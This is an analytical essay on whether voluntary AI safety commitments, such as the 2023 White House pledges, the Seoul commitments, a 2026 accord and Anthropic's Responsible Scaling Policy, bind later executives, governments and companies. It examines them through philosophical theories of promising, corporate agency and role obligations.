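# Whether AI Developers and Governments Are Bound by Safety Commitments Made by Earlier Actors

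## Which safety commitments exist and who made them

A safety commitment is a public statement by a company or government that it will do something, or refrain from doing something, to limit risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, many governments and the companies that build advanced AI have made such commitments. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and, in some cases, to stop building a model whose risks they cannot control. Governments have promised to cooperate on testing and to work out together what counts as too dangerous. Nearly all these commitments are voluntary, and some fall due only after the people who made them have left.

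On 29 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a White House accord under which each company is to bring in an independent auditor for its AI safety controls and have a board committee oversee them (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board named Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, as interim chief executive. The board's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that it expected "customer commitments" to continue without interruption (Engadget, *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*).

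It is doubtful whether an audit of Nvidia's own models is a customer commitment. Suppose that Huang signed the accord and has since left, and that Kress, or whoever follows her, finds the auditor expensive and the committee a nuisance. Does she have to keep the accord, even though she did not sign it? A minister can face the same question when a predecessor from another party has signed a summit declaration on the country's behalf. Here Huang is the earlier actor, who made the commitment, and Kress is the later actor, who holds the same office when it falls due.

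### Frontier models, safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most of the commitments concern frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, but the exact wording varies in ways that matter to a successor. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the pledges companies signed in May 2024, defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Where the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mention particular models, they cover only those "more powerful than any currently released models", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "currently" means July 2023, they cover almost any serious model of 2026. If it means the day of release, a company that trails its rivals could keep releasing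 models that the commitments never cover. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for a second group of companies that September, closed this gap by comparing each new model with the signing company's own best one.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to that month's edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve included provisions for updating the policy.

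Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. If a model has a given capability, the developer must put specified protections in place before work continues. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has two such commitments for biological weapons. If a model can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Meta's policy was to stop developing a model that had reached Meta's critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. xAI used looser wording, describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

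An if-then commitment inherently raises the question of whether a company's future leaders are bound by it. The company decides now what it will do when a certain capability appears, without knowing when that will happen or who will be in charge. The commitment is useful largely because the company makes it before facing pressure to release a finished model, so it would be much less useful if it lapsed whenever management changed.

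### The main commitments and their terms

| Date | Commitment and maker | Addressee | What the maker promised | Stated duration | Revision reserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments; seven companies, then eight more | The US government and the American public | Eight undertakings, among them testing, security for unreleased models and public reporting | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | No, though companies may add commitments |
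| From September 2023 | Safety frameworks; twelve companies by December 2025 | The public; usually no named addressee | Protections, and in most cases a halt, tied to dangerous capabilities | No fixed term; each version holds until the next | Yes, in all twelve |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration; 28 countries and the European Union | One another | Cooperation on AI safety | None | No clause |
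| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments; sixteen companies, later twenty | The British and South Korean governments, which announced them, and the public | A published safety framework; no development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | None; frameworks due by the next summit, in France | Yes, with public reasons |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the European Union) and Ministerial Statement (27 nations) | One another | Cooperation; work on shared risk thresholds | None | No clause |
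| September 2026 | White House Accord; leaders of six companies, with President Trump | Customers and the public | Four layers of controls and audits | No end date reported | None reported; regular meetings on standards |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign in 2023, according to the Biden administration fact sheet preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Nvidia joined in the second group, which the administration announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Both groups promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy.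 They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, provide ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what each model can and cannot do, research societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The sentence on duration is the important one for later actors. The companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force. A manager who wants to be free of the promise can argue that intending something is weaker than undertaking it. But the end point is a change in the law, regardless of who runs the company, so the natural reading is that the signatories meant the commitments to survive a change of management. The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, or whether a state or European law would be enough. OpenAI repeated the clause on its own website, in *Moving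 AI governance forward*, which makes it hard for the company to describe the text as merely the government's.

The commitments were less substantial than Biden suggested when he called them "real" and "concrete" and spoke of the industry's "fundamental obligation to Americans" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Associated Press noted, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, found no explicit account of how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A successor could therefore run every test and release a model regardless of the results without breaking the commitments as written.

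The Seoul commitments went further on this point. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, with input from trusted bodies such as its home government. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as the science develops, and said they would publish their reasons for any change. Those paragraphs include the undertaking not to develop or deploy, which is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading even the strictest promise in the document may change. On a narrower reading, the clause allows only changes justified by the state of the science. A new chief executive could then replace a test that had turned out to be poor, but could not drop the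 undertaking because it had become inconvenient. On either reading, she would have to explain the change publicly. Four more companies joined after the summit, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Nvidia among the participants.

Governments promised less, and mostly to one another. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in England in November 2023, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed a "common dedication" to international cooperation on AI in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 nations made a more specific commitment, to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the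 British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Companies also made promises around these summits. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) stated that the company "remains committed" to what it had promised at both summits. When a company renews a promise like this, its current leaders make the promise themselves, so it concerns them even if leaders don't inherit their predecessors' promises.

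The accord that Huang signed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is one page long. (Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Trump also signed the accord, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Its terms, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, say that a company must monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories chose no common auditor or testing method. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, cites reports that Zuckerberg drafted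 the document, so one of the signatories may have chosen its terms.

The wording is relevant to successors in two ways. The signatories were individuals, but they wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Also, the companies of 2023 expected their commitments to end once regulation arrived, while those of 2026 declared that the controls were critical "regardless of whether this is required".

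Kress took over several commitments. Besides the accord, Nvidia had signed the White House commitments of September 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and it had published its own risk framework.

### How the actor changes

Nvidia's is the simplest kind of change. The company, its staff and its business stay as they were, and a new leader takes over.

A company that restructures may move its model development into a new legal entity, take on different owners or rewrite the purposes its directors must serve, while most of the same people keep doing the same work. In an acquisition, another firm may buy the signatory, or buy only its models and hire its engineers. The buyer may have made no safety commitment, or one that conflicts with the signatory's.

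A state usually remains when its government changes. The British announcement of the Seoul Ministerial Statement now carries a banner attributing it to "the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government", although the statement itself refers to nations. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) traces this sequence.

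Microsoft and Amazon joined both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting of September 2026 without signing the accord. A company founded next year will have signed nothing and will have no predecessor whose promises it could keep. Any duty to follow the industry's earlier promises would have to come from another source, such as the risks themselves or the benefits it gets from its rivals' restraint.

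### Bound in law, bound morally, or with reason to comply

To ask whether Kress is bound by Huang's signature is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether the law binds her company, so that a court or regulator could order Nvidia to hire the auditor or penalise it for failing to. Hindustan Times describes the accord as not legally enforceable. A separate law can still apply to a voluntary commitment. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer has considerable freedom over what the framework contains, but may have to answer to the state for departing from it.

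The moral question is whether Nvidia, or Kress herself, would wrong anyone by dropping the audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a president cannot make an accord morally binding by saying so. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the duty fell on Huang, who could carry it out only while he ran the company, or on Nvidia, which still can. A moral duty of this sort may have real weight and still give way to something more important.

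Finally, prudence concerns whether keeping the commitment serves the later actor's own aims. Kress might keep the audit because customers value it, or because a visible breach would invite regulation or prompt rivals to drop their own safeguards. Most of these reasons disappear if nobody would notice the breach, whereas any moral duty would remain. Prudential reasons can also apply where no promise exists. If large buyers of AI services start to ask for an auditor's report, Microsoft and Amazon will have much the same reason to obtain one as the companies that signed.

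## When a published commitment counts as a promise

A later actor can inherit only the obligations an earlier actor took on, so Kress can be bound by Huang's promise only if Huang made one. Calling a statement a "commitment" doesn't settle whether it is a promise, because companies use the word for statements of very different strength.

A person makes a promise when she tells someone, the promisee, that she will do something, intends the promisee to understand that she is taking on a duty to do it, and lets the promisee decide whether to hold her to it or release her. Most philosophers add that the promisee must accept the promise, or at least not refuse it.

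We can distinguish a promise from similar statements by asking what has gone wrong if the thing never happens. If it was a forecast, the speaker was mistaken. If it was a statement of intent, she changed her mind, which she is free to do, though she may owe a warning to people she knows are counting on her. A policy is a rule that an organisation sets for its own staff. Employees who ignore it do wrong, but the managers who made it can normally amend it. A conditional offer ("we will pause if you will") creates no duty until the other side takes it up. A conditional promise, which is the form if-then commitments take, creates a duty from the start, even though nothing falls due until the condition is met.

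One document can mix speculation, forecasts and commitments. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that its internal predictions of what a new model could do "are not hard commitments", and it called its ideas about the highest risk levels speculative. It expected its rules for the next generation of models to be "difficult, binding constraints", which is strictly speaking a forecast about a commitment. It also committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

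### Why promises bind

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), thought it absurd that a form of words could create a duty by itself, and compared the idea to transubstantiation. His own explanation starts with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first and can't count on any help in return. So both harvest alone and lose part of the crop. People solve this problem with a convention that anyone who uses certain words accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails to do what he said. Everyone gains from the convention, so people come to disapprove of those who break it, and for Hume this disapproval makes the duty a moral one. He held that expressing a resolution creates no duty, but that a speaker who uses the words of promise is bound even if he secretly plans to cheat.

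A single breach rarely does much harm to the convention of promising, so it is unclear on Hume's account why each promise matters. John Rawls answered in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that anyone who makes a promise is using a fair practice for his own benefit and so has to do his part in it. This explains why breaking a promise is unfair, but it makes the breach unfair to everyone who upholds the practice, whereas the person with the complaint seems to be the promisee.

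In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that the duty to keep a promise comes from the expectation that a promisor deliberately creates in the promisee, and needs no convention. Under his Principle F, you must do what you deliberately led someone to expect of you if you knew that she wanted to be sure of it, you were trying to assure her, you had good reason to think you had succeeded, and both of you understood all this. You are excused only if she releases you or you have some special justification.

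Scanlon also proposed two principles weaker than Principle F. People must take care not to lead others into false expectations that will cause them a loss. Anyone who has created such expectations, even through negligence, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning or compensation can be enough to meet these two duties, but under Principle F people must do what they promised.

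In *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raised the worry that Principle F is circular. The promisee needs some reason to expect you to perform. If her reason is that you will have a duty to perform, and you have that duty only once she expects you to perform, then the expectation and the duty each require the other to exist first. The worry is less serious for companies, because people may have other reasons to expect a company to perform, such as what it would lose by publicly backing out.

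In *Promises and Obligations* (1977), Joseph Raz describes promising as a power to create duties. A promisor communicates an intention to take on a duty by that very communication, and gives the promisee a right to performance. Raz thinks people have this power because being able to bind themselves to one another is valuable. When deciding whether to perform, the promisor should set aside some considerations that would otherwise count, such as ordinary inconvenience, although a grave enough reason can still defeat the promise. Raz's account does not require the promisee to believe anything, so a promise to a confirmed sceptic binds as much as any other. Hume's complaint still applies, because the usefulness of such a power does not show that anyone has it.

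### Reserving the right to revise

A clause that lets a company update its safety framework might allow it to change a commitment whenever it likes, only on certain grounds (such as new scientific evidence), or only by a fixed procedure.

In contract law, an illusory promise has the form of a promise but leaves the speaker free not to perform, as in "I will buy your grain if I feel like it." American courts hold that someone who says this has given nothing in exchange for the other side's promise, so there is usually no contract.

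However, courts try to avoid that result. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer had given a businessman the exclusive right to market her endorsements, and he had not expressly agreed to do anything in return. New York's highest court held that he had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court upheld an arbitration scheme that the employer could change. The employer had to give ten days' notice, and it could not apply a change to disputes it already knew about. A promise can therefore still be binding if the promisor has the power to revise it, provided that the promisor must announce the change and can't use it to escape obligations already due.

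Philosophers' accounts of promising differ on how to treat a reserved right to revise. For Hume, the effect of the words depends on how listeners generally understand them. A company that says "we commit to this, but may revise it" puts less of its credibility at risk than one that says "we commit to this". It can't fairly accept the trust people would give the unqualified statement and later invoke its right to revise.

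On Scanlon's account, reserving the right to revise a commitment changes what the listener can reasonably expect. If she knows that the company may drop the commitment for any reason, she has no assurance, and the company can hardly have meant to give her any. But if the company has led her to think that it will revise the commitment only for certain kinds of reason, she has an assurance that it won't revise it for other reasons. Everything the company did to shape her expectation counts, including what its staff told her in conversation.

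Raz's account gives more weight to the terms of the undertaking. An employee who agrees to work until she gives a month's notice has a duty, though a limited one. But a speaker who undertakes to do something "until I decide otherwise" has not communicated any intention to bind himself to do it, and has at most bound himself to follow the procedure for changing his mind.

### Who can release the company

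If a promisee has the power to release the promisor, one can look for the promisee by asking who has that power. This test helps with the White House commitments of 2023, which companies made to an administration that left office in January 2025.

President Biden and his officials received the companies' commitments as holders of public office, and the regulation that was to replace those commitments could easily take longer than one presidency. It is hard to believe that the companies made their promise to them as individuals, because then Biden and his officials could still release the companies from it today, as private citizens.

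The companies more plausibly made their promises to the state. On that view, the Trump administration inherited the right to hold them to those promises and could give up that right. Revoking Biden's executive order on AI did not release the companies, because an executive order instructs federal agencies and the companies' promises were not part of it. Merely taking no interest in the promises does not release the companies either.

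Biden spoke of an obligation to Americans, which suggests that the companies made their promise to the public. But the public can release a company only through its government, so in practice this is much the same as saying the promise was made to the state. One difference is that if the government holds the claim on the public's behalf, it would do wrong to trade it away for a favour, even though the company might then be free of its promise.

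People who relied on a commitment have a different kind of complaint. An engineer may have joined a company because of its safety policy, and no government can waive her claim. Reliance alone doesn't make her a promisee, since a person can overhear a promise to somebody else and plan around it. For her to have a claim, the company must have meant to assure her, or at least have known that she was counting on the policy. If it only knew, Scanlon's weaker principles apply, and they may entitle her to a warning but not to have the company keep the policy.

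The White House commitments are best read as made by the companies to the United States, for the benefit of the public. It is harder to say who safety frameworks are addressed to, because they usually don't name anyone. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it offered the policy as "useful inspiration" to policymakers, nonprofit organisations and other companies. Offering people inspiration does not normally amount to promising them something. Anthropic came closer to addressing a government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an undated statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. The statement highlighted "our commitment to pause the scaling", but also described Anthropic as "unilaterally adopting" the policy. That wording informs the British government, and perhaps reassures it, but does not give it a right to hold Anthropic to the commitment.

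The policy is indirectly linked to a promisee, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) states that it also "helps satisfy" the company's White House and Seoul commitments. The governments that received the Seoul undertaking could complain if Anthropic had no stopping point at all, even if they had no right to the particular one in its policy.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

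The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Models of the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level.

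It also set out how this would work. Staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that accounts for both better methods and more hardware) and every three months, using tests designed to give early warning. If a test gave a warning before the protections were ready, the company would stop training while it analysed the risk. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights at once and senior managers would consider deleting them. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. These provisions are much more detailed than a statement of good intentions needs to be.

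From the beginning, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the company's directors, and the company would publish changes before they took effect. It told readers that most changes would be "incremental", such as a new level or slightly different tests. The only substantial loosening it described was for an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, the company would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as it could. A footnote added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

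In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic kept the central commitment and described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The important change was in another footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, explains that the company replaced the narrow emergency exception with a broader one. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own and would in that case press the US government to regulate. Other companies have similar competitor clauses.

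With the new version, Anthropic published a list of its failures to follow the old one. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one field were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. By reporting even a three-day delay as a failure, Anthropic treated the policy as binding, at least while it was in force.

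Smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, one of the main elements of the 2023 policy. In May, the same month it first put its ASL-3 protections into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards, including protection against theft by most governments' hackers, into the second group and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also undertook to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of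 goals that it called "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still says it will delay in two situations. It will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety cases and it can't yet match them. In other situations, it can choose. An amendment in April, which Anthropic described as a clarification, states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, whereas in 2023 it had said that it would have to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in place by July, still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors in its table of contents.

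Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The US federal government had shifted its priorities toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could become more dangerous.

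### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the general idea of such policies in 2023, but he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, well after the company had adopted its policy. He is therefore a later actor of a sort, revising a commitment that others at the company had made. Anthropic had the same chief executive throughout.

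His defence is partly that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might relax important commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He had thought of the 2023 document as a first version, to be tried out and improved. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

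The rest of the defence is about rigid rules. If finding a model dangerous would force the company to stop work, its staff have a reason not to find it dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that this was distorting Anthropic's assessments, and that a company can describe its risks more honestly when the description doesn't trigger a halt. He adds that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write rules that would still be sensible several years later. This may well be right, but it shows only that the commitment was a poor one, and a poor commitment can still be a promise.

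Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that employees had presented the policy as binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects the evidence. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy properly.

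Hubinger has since said that he was explaining where the policy drew its lines, not claiming that they would never move. That is a fair reading of the exchange taken alone. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thought the exchange was a bad example, but he accepted the broader charge. He thought much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects, and he called this poor judgement. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who were worried about safety.

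The number of people who relied on the pause commitment is less certain. Critics say some people chose their careers partly because of it, and Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises people had relied on. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or of who made important plans because of the commitment. Thomas's admission about recruitment supports the critics, but it doesn't show whether any particular person would have acted differently.

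The two sides are closer on what Anthropic should do now. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz writes that hardly anyone wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Both maintain that the company should answer for breaking its word, even if it had good reason to.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two. They find that the competitor clause made the old commitments "conditional in principle", but that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. They think the company had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the competitor clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other safeguards, the option they prefer. Their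 first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative but softened as they studied the new reporting requirements.

Their reading fits the policy from October 2024 onward, but not during its first thirteen months. As they note, the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, so anyone who took a job at Anthropic in early 2024 had read a much firmer text.

Version 3.0 was not an application of the competitor clause either. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". The old clause let the company cross a threshold after a reckless rival had done so, but the new policy, as Mowshowitz points out, lets it cross first. Anyone who argues that Anthropic had always allowed for this change has to rely on its general power to amend the policy, which is a much weaker ground than a published exception.

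### What Anthropic had promised

By Hume's standard, Anthropic made a promise of some kind. "We commit to pause" is the conventional language of promising, and the company gained the trust that such language brings. But there was hardly any convention for numbered policies that contain both firm commitments and a procedure for changing them, so people understood the same words differently. The quarrel over version 3.0 is partly about which convention to adopt. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against loosening. Mowshowitz replies that public anger at a broken commitment was the only thing enforcing it. Hume's theory supports Mowshowitz here, because a speaker who risks no loss of trust by changing course has not used the convention of promising.

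On Scanlon's account, what Anthropic owes each person depends on what it led that person to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, said that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Anthropic raised no expectation in him, so under Principle F it owes him nothing. An ordinary reader of the 2023 text could expect a pause unless the board changed the rules, and could expect any changes to be modest. A recruit has the strongest claim if she asked whether the company would really stop, heard from senior staff that it would, and took the job for that reason. If those staff were speaking for the company, Principle F comes close to applying in full, and only her consent or a special justification would release Anthropic. If they were giving their own opinion, the company still had a weaker duty to correct an impression it knew about and benefited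 from. Anthropic met part of that duty by announcing the change before reaching the higher thresholds, but the warning came too late for people who had already joined.

Raz's account is the most favourable to Anthropic, which named no promisee and gave its own board the power to end the commitment. A promisor who can release himself has not given anyone else a right to performance. On these terms, the company undertook to follow the rule while it stood, and to change it only through the board and in public. The Texas court's test gives a similar result. Anthropic gave notice and changed the rule before the higher thresholds had triggered a pause, so it was not escaping a duty that had already fallen due.

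The 2023 pause commitment was more than a statement of intent, but it was not an unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic committed to pause under the rule for as long as the rule stood and to change the rule openly, and it kept that commitment. It also led people to believe that it would not abandon the rule because its competitors were careless. That assurance is the best candidate for a broken promise. The company began to withdraw it in a footnote in October 2024, well before the public argument over version 3.0.

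A future chief executive of Anthropic would inherit little of the pause commitment. She would still inherit the undertakings to publish Risk Reports, maintain the ASL-3 protections and delay when the company has a clear lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should now describe even these as intentions, since it has shown that it will revise a commitment when it changes its mind. But in its policy the company still calls some of them commitments and explicitly labels other goals as something less, so it can't easily claim later that readers were wrong to rely on that distinction.

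## When a later actor is the same organisation

The simplest reason to think that Kress has to keep the White House accord is that Huang signed it for Nvidia, which still exists. On this view, the promise belongs to the company she now runs and did not pass to her from Huang, just as Nvidia still owed its bondholders their money after he resigned.

This works only if a company itself can make a promise, and isn't just a convenient name for whoever works there. Even then, a particular person has to hire the auditor, and she may ask why the company's duty should fall on her.

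### Organisations that outlast their members

Peter French, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), argued that a company can act because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. The company has decided something when its directors vote for it by the proper procedure and for reasons that fit the company's policies, but not when the same directors agree on it over dinner. The structure stays in place as people come and go, and the promises the company has made through it stay in place too.

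"The company decided" can't always be shorthand for what most of the directors thought, as Christian List and Philip Pettit show in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a company must pause training if its model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate. One director thinks both conditions hold. Another thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate, and a third thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model is harmless. A majority accepts each condition, yet two of the three directors oppose a pause. If the board follows the majority on every question, the company will hold that both conditions are met and that it need not pause, which contradicts its own rule. To be consistent, the company must sometimes go against what most of its directors think.

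The same thing happens over time. One board adopts the rule, a later board finds the capability, and a third, with new members, has to decide about the pause. If each board ignored what the others had decided, the company would keep contradicting itself and nobody could deal with it. List and Pettit think a group is an agent only if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly consistently. A new board can therefore revise an earlier decision, but it can't act as if that decision had never been made. Anyone's claim to have the commitment kept comes from the promise, not from consistency alone, and the company can still be held to that promise because it still exists.

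In *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), Margaret Gilbert argues that people form a joint commitment when they openly express their readiness to do something together as a body. Each then owes it to the others to do her part, and nobody can cancel the commitment alone. The members can also commit to letting a board decide for them, and its decisions then bind them all.

These accounts differ over people who join later. For French, and for List and Pettit, a newcomer's consent does not affect whether the company still has its duty. For Gilbert, a newcomer becomes a party to the commitment only by expressing her readiness to join. Accepting a job under a chief executive and a board would normally be enough, even for decisions she has never heard of. But the members owe the duties Gilbert describes to each other, so these duties explain why one director may complain that another is ignoring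 the safety policy, but not why the public may complain. Gilbert accounts for promises to outsiders by treating a promise as a decision that promisor and promisee make together, which fits a negotiated contract much better than a policy on a website.

The difference nearly mattered in practice in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. If they had gone, French would have said that OpenAI still existed and was still bound by its promises, even with a board and hardly any staff. Gilbert could have said that the 700 kept whatever commitments they had to one another. The board took Altman back within days, but the episode still shows a weakness in the structural view, since a promisor can survive while losing nearly everything it needs to keep its promise.

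### What a new office-holder takes on

An organisation can switch off a training run only through people. Saying "Nvidia promised" may therefore look like a way of binding Kress to Huang's promise without asking her. This should worry anyone who thinks promises are binding because whoever made them chose to be bound.

The usual reply is that she chose the office. Michael Hardimon argues in *Role Obligations* (1994) that a person who freely takes on a role accepts its duties as a package, without agreeing to each one. A doctor who takes over a practice has to see the patients to whom her predecessor promised follow-up appointments. She knew that a practice has patients, and she also took over its income and authority.

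Kress accepts a narrower duty than the organisation's. In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins holds that when a group has a duty, each member must use her role, as far as she can, to help the group fulfil it. If the accord binds Nvidia, Kress should propose an auditor, ask for the budget and not use her powers to obstruct the audit. If the board then refuses the money, Nvidia has broken its commitment, but Kress may have done all that her own duty required.

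Lawyers routinely draft agreements on this understanding. A deputy general counsel signed OpenAI's restructuring agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), and both signatories declared that they had authority "to bind their respective Party". The agreement would not end if he changed jobs. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the chair of OpenAI's safety committee must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the new company's. It says the chair will "initially" be Zico Kolter, so the rule applies to whoever holds the post.

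The reply is weaker when someone was less free to refuse the office. A chief executive can read the company's public commitments before she accepts, and she generally has other offers. Kress had little time, but she was already Nvidia's chief financial officer when Huang signed. The reply is weaker for a junior researcher whose visa depends on her job, and for someone who joined before the company made the commitment. No one can accept a duty that the company kept secret from her.

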